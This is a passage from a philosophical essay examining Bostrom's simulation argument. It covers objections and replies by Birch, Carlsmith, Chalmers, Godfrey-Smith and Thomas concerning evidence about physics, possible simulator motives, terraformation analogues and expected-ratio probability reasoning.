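Birch allows that the selective scepticism would be reasonable if simulated and unsimulated people had equally reliable evidence about the limits of computation, because it would then not matter which we were. Faithful ancestor simulations would nearly meet this condition, since their inhabitants would discover the same physics as the simulators' ancestors did. Birch thinks we have no reason to expect such fidelity, as posthumans might radically mislead the people they create. This objection is fair, but it is weaker against a careful reconstruction of the past than against an invented world, which gives Bostrom another reason to prefer ancestor simulations.

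Bostrom replies to this kind of objection in his FAQ by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is reliable, and the original reasoning makes it highly probable that at least one of the three propositions is true. Bostrom concludes that his argument's conclusion holds in either case, whatever the simulators' physics.

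Even if we are simulated, the third proposition does not follow, because it is about almost everyone with experiences like ours. Birch points out that our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. The reply therefore supports only the conclusion that one of Bostrom's three propositions is true or we are simulated anyway.

In the original argument, someone whose credence in the first two propositions together is 70% must have a credence of about 30% or more in being simulated. The four-way version imposes no such requirement, and Birch alters Bostrom's DNA example to show why. A doctor tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you know that doctors reliably give the true figure only to people who do not carry it. If you have no prior reason to think that you lack the sequence, you have no reason to trust the figure. If you do have such a reason,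 you have evidence about yourself and should not rely on the statistic alone. Either way, you need not be at least 60% confident that you carry it. Our evidence about computing power is similar, because we can take it at face value only if we are not simulated.

Carlsmith criticises the other half of Bostrom's reply. Once we suppose that we are not in a simulation, reasoning from that supposition cannot give us any credence that we are. The remaining possibilities are that few civilisations mature, that few run ancestor simulations, and that we belong to a tiny unsimulated minority. The indifference principle was supposed to make the last of these unreasonable to believe.

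Chalmers uses a similar pair of cases to argue for the stronger conclusion that we are probably simulated. He says that if our evidence about computing is badly misleading, a simulation is the most likely explanation, and otherwise the original argument applies. Carlsmith objects that the evidence could mislead us for other reasons. We might be wrong about how powerful future computers will be, in which case there is a sim blocker. Chalmers does count excessive demand for computing power as a possible sim blocker, and he admits that the simulation argument can easily become an argument for scepticism about some scientific knowledge. The two-case replies may help defend a claim that one of several things is true, but we cannot use them to work out how large M is in a world whose physics we do not know.

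### Terraformed planets and created universes

In the FAQ, Bostrom considers a different way of generalising the argument, which keeps its structure but replaces computer simulation with terraforming. He calls this a "terraformation argument". Its conclusion would be that either almost all civilisations at our stage fail to become capable of terraforming, almost all of those that become capable decide against it, or we almost certainly live on a planet that an advanced civilisation terraformed and seeded with life.

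The terraforming argument assumes that civilisations cannot tell directly whether somebody terraformed their planet, that those who terraform do it on a large scale, and that creatures like us evolve on the planets they terraform. Timing also matters, because we can work out how old the universe is, and few earlier civilisations may have had time to terraform many planets by now. The argument has one advantage over the simulation argument, because a terraformed planet is in the same universe as its makers. Its inhabitants can study the physics their makers had to work with, so Birch's objection does not arise.

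Bostrom also describes a "cosmoformation argument", about civilisations that cause new universes to form. He thinks the simulation argument is easy to adapt to this case, but that we might learn less from the adapted version. It would not be very surprising if no civilisation could create a universe, and it would perhaps be less shocking to learn that somebody had created ours than that we live in a computer.

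Cannon's *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025) combines all these possibilities in one formula. Cannon had already argued in *Creation Argument* (2008) that either we almost certainly live in a created world or we will almost certainly never create many worlds like our own. The newer formula adds the average number of simulated worlds to the average number created by other means. It covers only creators who came before us and whose physics was like ours. Cannon uses the restriction on physics to infer what our creators could have built from what we could build, but for simulated worlds this assumes a resemblance in physics that Birch says we have no reason to expect.

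The formula also gives the share of people who live in created worlds of any kind, which can be very different from f_sim. Suppose one earlier civilisation in a hundred creates worlds, each such civilisation creates ten simulated worlds and 990 terraformed ones, and every world has the same population. About 91% of people then live in created worlds, but fewer than 1% live in simulations.

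## What simulators would want

One of the three possible outcomes in Bostrom's argument is that almost no posthumans would be interested in running simulations, so a critic who doubts that they would bother has not found a mistake in it.

Bostrom made a similar point in 2009. A year earlier, the philosopher Anthony Brueckner had described him in the journal *Analysis* as arguing that we should believe we are simulated. Brueckner also objected, as Thomas reports, that the probability of simulated people greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones is inscrutable. In his reply, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom says that he neither believes we are simulated nor argues that we should believe it, and that he does not claim simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. He spends most of the rest of the reply on a separate objection, that simulated people could not add to the simulated population by running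 simulations themselves because they only seem to build computers. Bostrom answers that when one program emulates another, the machine really does carry out the second program's computation. But he doubts that simulations within simulations would raise the total, since the unsimulated simulators would have to supply all the computing power and might respond by running fewer simulations.

Assigning a credence to the simulation hypothesis requires an estimate of the probability Brueckner called inscrutable, though reaching the three-way conclusion does not. If we assume for simplicity that exactly one of the three propositions is true, your credence that you are simulated is roughly what remains after you assign credences to the first two. The second of these is a claim about motives.

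Bostrom's figures illustrate the dependence. In 2003 he advised dividing credence roughly evenly among the three propositions, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), an essay for a book on the *Matrix* films, he calls "something like 20%" quite reasonable. Someone who lowers the hypothesis from a third to 20% and leaves the first proposition at a third must raise the second from about 33% to 47%. Bostrom mentions no discovery about posthumans that would justify this change, and says in the same essay that we have no strong evidence for or against any of the three.

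The even split is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from Bostrom's indifference principle either. He stresses that the principle covers only uncertainty about which observer you are, and does not tell you to treat rival hypotheses as equally likely because you can't choose between them. In the 2025 FAQ, he recommends only that each proposition be given "some non-negligible probability", which 10% would satisfy as well as a third. He avoids giving a figure for the simulation hypothesis there, partly because it might suggest false precision. He notes that people often accept the argument and then find it obvious which proposition is true, though they disagree about which, and he thinks many if not all of them are overconfident.

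In an email exchange published by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011), Bostrom wrote that we would have to think specifically about simulators' motives to learn much more from the simulation hypothesis, and that we should be "diffident but not necessarily completely despairing" about working them out.

### Why disinterest would have to be nearly universal

The second proposition requires almost all posthuman civilisations to lack interest in running ancestor simulations. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and each interested one runs a trillion ancestor simulations, then at most one posthuman civilisation in ten billion can be interested for the simulated fraction to stay at or below a half. One rich enthusiast might be enough to make a civilisation count as interested, since a planet-sized computer could simulate 60,000 histories a second, or 216 million an hour.

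Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might all choose not to run ancestor simulations because they come to think it wrong to inflict suffering on the people inside. He doubts that this view is clearly right, since we tend to think it good that the human race exists despite its suffering. Even if every civilisation prohibited these simulations, each would need a social order able to enforce the ban on members who disagreed.

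Alternatively, posthumans might lose the desire to run ancestor simulations. This would have to happen to almost every individual with enough resources, in almost every civilisation, and Bostrom notes that many people alive now would run such simulations if they could. Yet he concedes that posthumans may find many of our desires silly. They may be so much more intelligent than we are that simulating their past would teach them almost nothing, and recreation may seem an inefficient way to get pleasure when they can stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. He concludes that if the second proposition is true, posthuman societies contain almost no fairly wealthy, independent people who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

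If civilisations decided independently whether to simulate people, it would be an impossible coincidence for only one in ten billion to be interested. But if any sufficiently intelligent being can see that simulating people is pointless or wrong, they will all abstain for the same reason. Although such a cause would have to work almost without exception to produce so small a fraction, we can't infer from the fraction how likely the cause is to exist. Bostrom can therefore consistently demand an explanation for the convergence and still give it a third of his credence.

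Harris proposes a common cause of this sort, building on Greene's work on the risk that simulators will shut a simulation down. Computing power at the ground level is finite. A civilisation that wants to simulate people should expect some of those people to want to run simulations too, and so on, until the ground-level computers can't support another level or somebody lower down ends a simulation as a precaution. No civilisation can be sure that it is at the ground level, so each would put itself in danger by running simulations and has a selfish reason not to start. Harris contrasts this with climate change, where a country can gain from polluting regardless of what other countries do.

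Bostrom answers on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that the convergence would still have to be very strong. A tiny fraction of civilisations might value simulations above their own safety, or a few members of a civilisation might run them against everyone else's interests, so Harris's reason has force only if it deters them too. In the example above, if one posthuman civilisation in a million ignored the danger, there would be 10,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one.

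Simulating an invented world whose people might build powerful computers is as risky as replaying the simulators' own past. A simulated Bronze Age that ends after a century would add no further levels of simulation, but nobody in it would have experiences much like ours.

### Historians, artists and tourists

*Why Make a Matrix?* also gives Bostrom's fullest list of reasons for running simulations, which extends beyond the ancestor simulations in his formula. Future historians might re-create their species' past or explore how it could have gone differently. Perhaps Napoleon conquered Europe in the simulators' world, and ours exists to show what would have happened if he had lost. Artists might make simulated worlds as people now make films and operas. The tourist industry might offer holidays in past eras, where visitors could meet the inhabitants. Bostrom expects future people to create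 many such worlds, including some that look like ours, if they are anything like present people and have the technology and the legal right.

He then withdraws much of this support. Posthumans may have redesigned their minds, he says, so we can't infer what they would do from what many people today would be tempted to do. Later in the essay he writes that we know almost nothing about their motives.

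The historian and the tourist need to simulate the simulators' own past, or something close to it, but the artist doesn't. Bostrom's reasons for disinterest also affect them differently. If simulations of the past have little scientific value, historians lose interest, but artists have no reason to stop. Easy, direct pleasure might end the tourists' interest but not the historians'. An ethical ban based on suffering would cover all of them, because a character invented by an artist can suffer as much as a replica of a real ancestor. Once we count simulations of people like us made for any purpose, an enforced ethical ban therefore looks like a better explanation of near-universal abstention than either of the other reasons on its own.

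### Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers

Godfrey-Smith considers science, recreation and profit as motives and finds none of them convincing. For science, as described earlier, simulating a small region for a short time might be enough. Recreation would be "rather sadistic" if the simulated people really undergo what they appear to undergo. Both motives would also leave a great deal of deception unexplained. For profit, Godfrey-Smith considers the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans as a source of electricity. The machines would have to feed the humans, so they would be turning chemical energy into electricity, when the difficult and useful task is to store electricity as fuel.

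The complaint that creating such a world would be sadistic applies to any simulated world as full of suffering as ours, whether or not it copies the simulators' past. But it can't show that nobody would create one. Bostrom says in *Why Make a Matrix?* that even if you would refuse, many others don't share your scruples, and his point holds if only a few of them have the computers.

Godfrey-Smith objects that the argument is undermined because we don't know simulators' motives. Chalmers replies that we have a positive reason to expect simulations, because people already find simpler ones useful. He allows that ethics, expense or disinterest could defeat that reason. But he thinks Godfrey-Smith has identified one way we might not be simulated and has given no reason to think it much more likely than the simulation hypothesis.

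That seems a little harsh, since the option of running a small simulation is a reason. Chalmers discusses small simulations later in the same paper, in reply to Schwitzgebel. Suppose simulators wanted to simulate only New York. A New Yorker who came home from San Francisco would need detailed memories of the place, and a New Yorker on a video call to California would need somebody convincing at the other end. Simulators would therefore have to model the outside world and its people in considerable detail, unless they directly controlled the New Yorkers' minds. Chalmers accepts that very small simulations, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes, would take much less computing power, but he finds it unclear why anyone would want them, and they would hold few people anyway.

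His answer is more persuasive about the size of simulations than about their number. The survey of possible universes he suggests could be enormous and still add little to the fraction of people like us who are simulated, because most of those universes might contain no such people.

Besides doubting the motives, Godfrey-Smith doubts that a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious. Chalmers also argues that even if we give only 10% credence to the claim that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and 10% to the claim that unsimulated beings will create many of them, we should have 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated, assuming the two claims are independent. He thinks 1% is enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

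The assumption that the two figures are independent is doubtful. If simulated people can be conscious, they can suffer, which gives simulators a reason not to create them, so the second figure might have to be lower once we grant the first. The result of 1% is also far below the roughly 25% that Chalmers himself gives the hypothesis, according to Godfrey-Smith. Much of the difference comes from views about consciousness, but someone who granted that simulated people can be conscious and kept the doubt about simulators' motives would still arrive at 10%.

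### Whether a small chance of interest is enough

Thomas argues that even a reader who strongly doubts that our descendants would want to simulate people like us should think we are probably simulated. The usual argument requires confidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas instead claims that, assuming I am *not* simulated, the expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person (the average weighted by probability) is high. Our descendants may well have no interest in simulating the twenty-first century, but if they could do it an enormous number of times with negligible resources, even on a whim, a small chance that they will is enough to make this average large.

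If I start by assuming that I am not simulated, my evidence about physics and human psychology is about ground-level reality, and I can use it to estimate what our descendants might do. Thomas therefore regards the argument as immune to Brueckner's objection. The argument still requires a guess about motives, but a rough lower limit is enough.

Thomas illustrates the argument with two possibilities. Assuming that I am not simulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people in the reference class, and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is

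0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

To get from this ratio to the odds that I am simulated, Thomas compares three situations:

- I am unsimulated, and there are no simulated people.
- I am unsimulated, and there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one.
- I am simulated, and there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one.

The first is nine times as likely as the second, because we began with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The third is 100 times as likely as the second, because in a world with 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds are 100 to 1 that I am simulated if I know nothing else relevant. The ratio of the three is therefore 9 : 1 : 100. The odds that I am simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. They are at least that high, since the list may leave out other ways of being simulated. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds that I am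 simulated are at least as great as the expected ratio if I know nothing else relevant.

The proof does not refer to ancestors. Thomas cites our descendants' possible interest in their own past as a reason to expect people on variants of twenty-first-century Earth, but a game set in a slightly altered London would supply such people just as well. The argument requires only a modest chance that somebody will produce people like us in vast numbers, for whatever reason.

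Carlsmith replies that Thomas accepts the lesson of the simulation argument at one step but fails to apply it at the next. The lesson is that we are very unlikely to be unsimulated people in a world with a great many simulated ones. Someone who accepts this should lower their credence in that situation, but Thomas keeps it at a ninth of the credence that there are no simulated people.

Suppose that the 10% in Thomas's example is your *overall* credence that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and that you keep it there. You must then divide it 100 to 1 in favour of being simulated, so about 9.9% goes to being simulated and 0.1% to being unsimulated in such a world. The other 90% is unchanged. On the assumption that you are unsimulated, the chance that simulated people are numerous falls from 10% to about 0.11%, and the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people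 falls from 10 to 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but it now implies that you should be only about 10% confident that you are simulated, rather than 91%.

This reply commits you to saying that if we are not simulated, our descendants will almost certainly not run many simulations, even though you have learned nothing new about their tastes, laws or budgets. Carlsmith admits that this is presumptuous. But Bostrom's 2003 paper ends with a similar claim, that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation unless we are living in one.

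Carlsmith thinks the alternative is worse. He returns to the world where simulations look infeasible, everyone opposes them and an asteroid is on its way. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters there, assuming they are unsimulated, give a one-in-a-trillion chance that their descendants will create a trillion trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is a trillion to one, so by Thomas's reasoning the forecasters should be almost certain they are simulated. Carlsmith doubts that the people trying to stop the asteroid should relax for this reason.

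This disagreement resembles the one about squid-people. If your starting credences in the two kinds of world are 90% and 10%, you get Thomas's answer by treating each person as a separate chance for your experiences to occur, which favours the more populous world, and Carlsmith's by not favouring populous worlds in this way. Thomas does not explicitly rely on favouring them, but anyone who refuses to do so has a reason to reject the 10% Thomas starts with. A modest chance that simulators would be interested therefore makes the simulation hypothesis probable only for someone who would still assign that chance on the assumption that we are unsimulated.

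What our descendants do might eventually give us better evidence about motives. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that if we go on to run ancestor simulations, we will have strong evidence against the first two propositions and will have to conclude that we are simulated. Thomas disputes this with an example in which people at the ground level create 100 simulated worlds, each of those worlds creates 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99% of the worlds contain no simulations. If the worlds have equal populations, the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1 before you know whether your world contains simulations, and 100 to 1 once you learn that it does. Learning that it does would show that at least one civilisation wanted to simulate people, but would also be some evidence that this civilisation was at the ground level.
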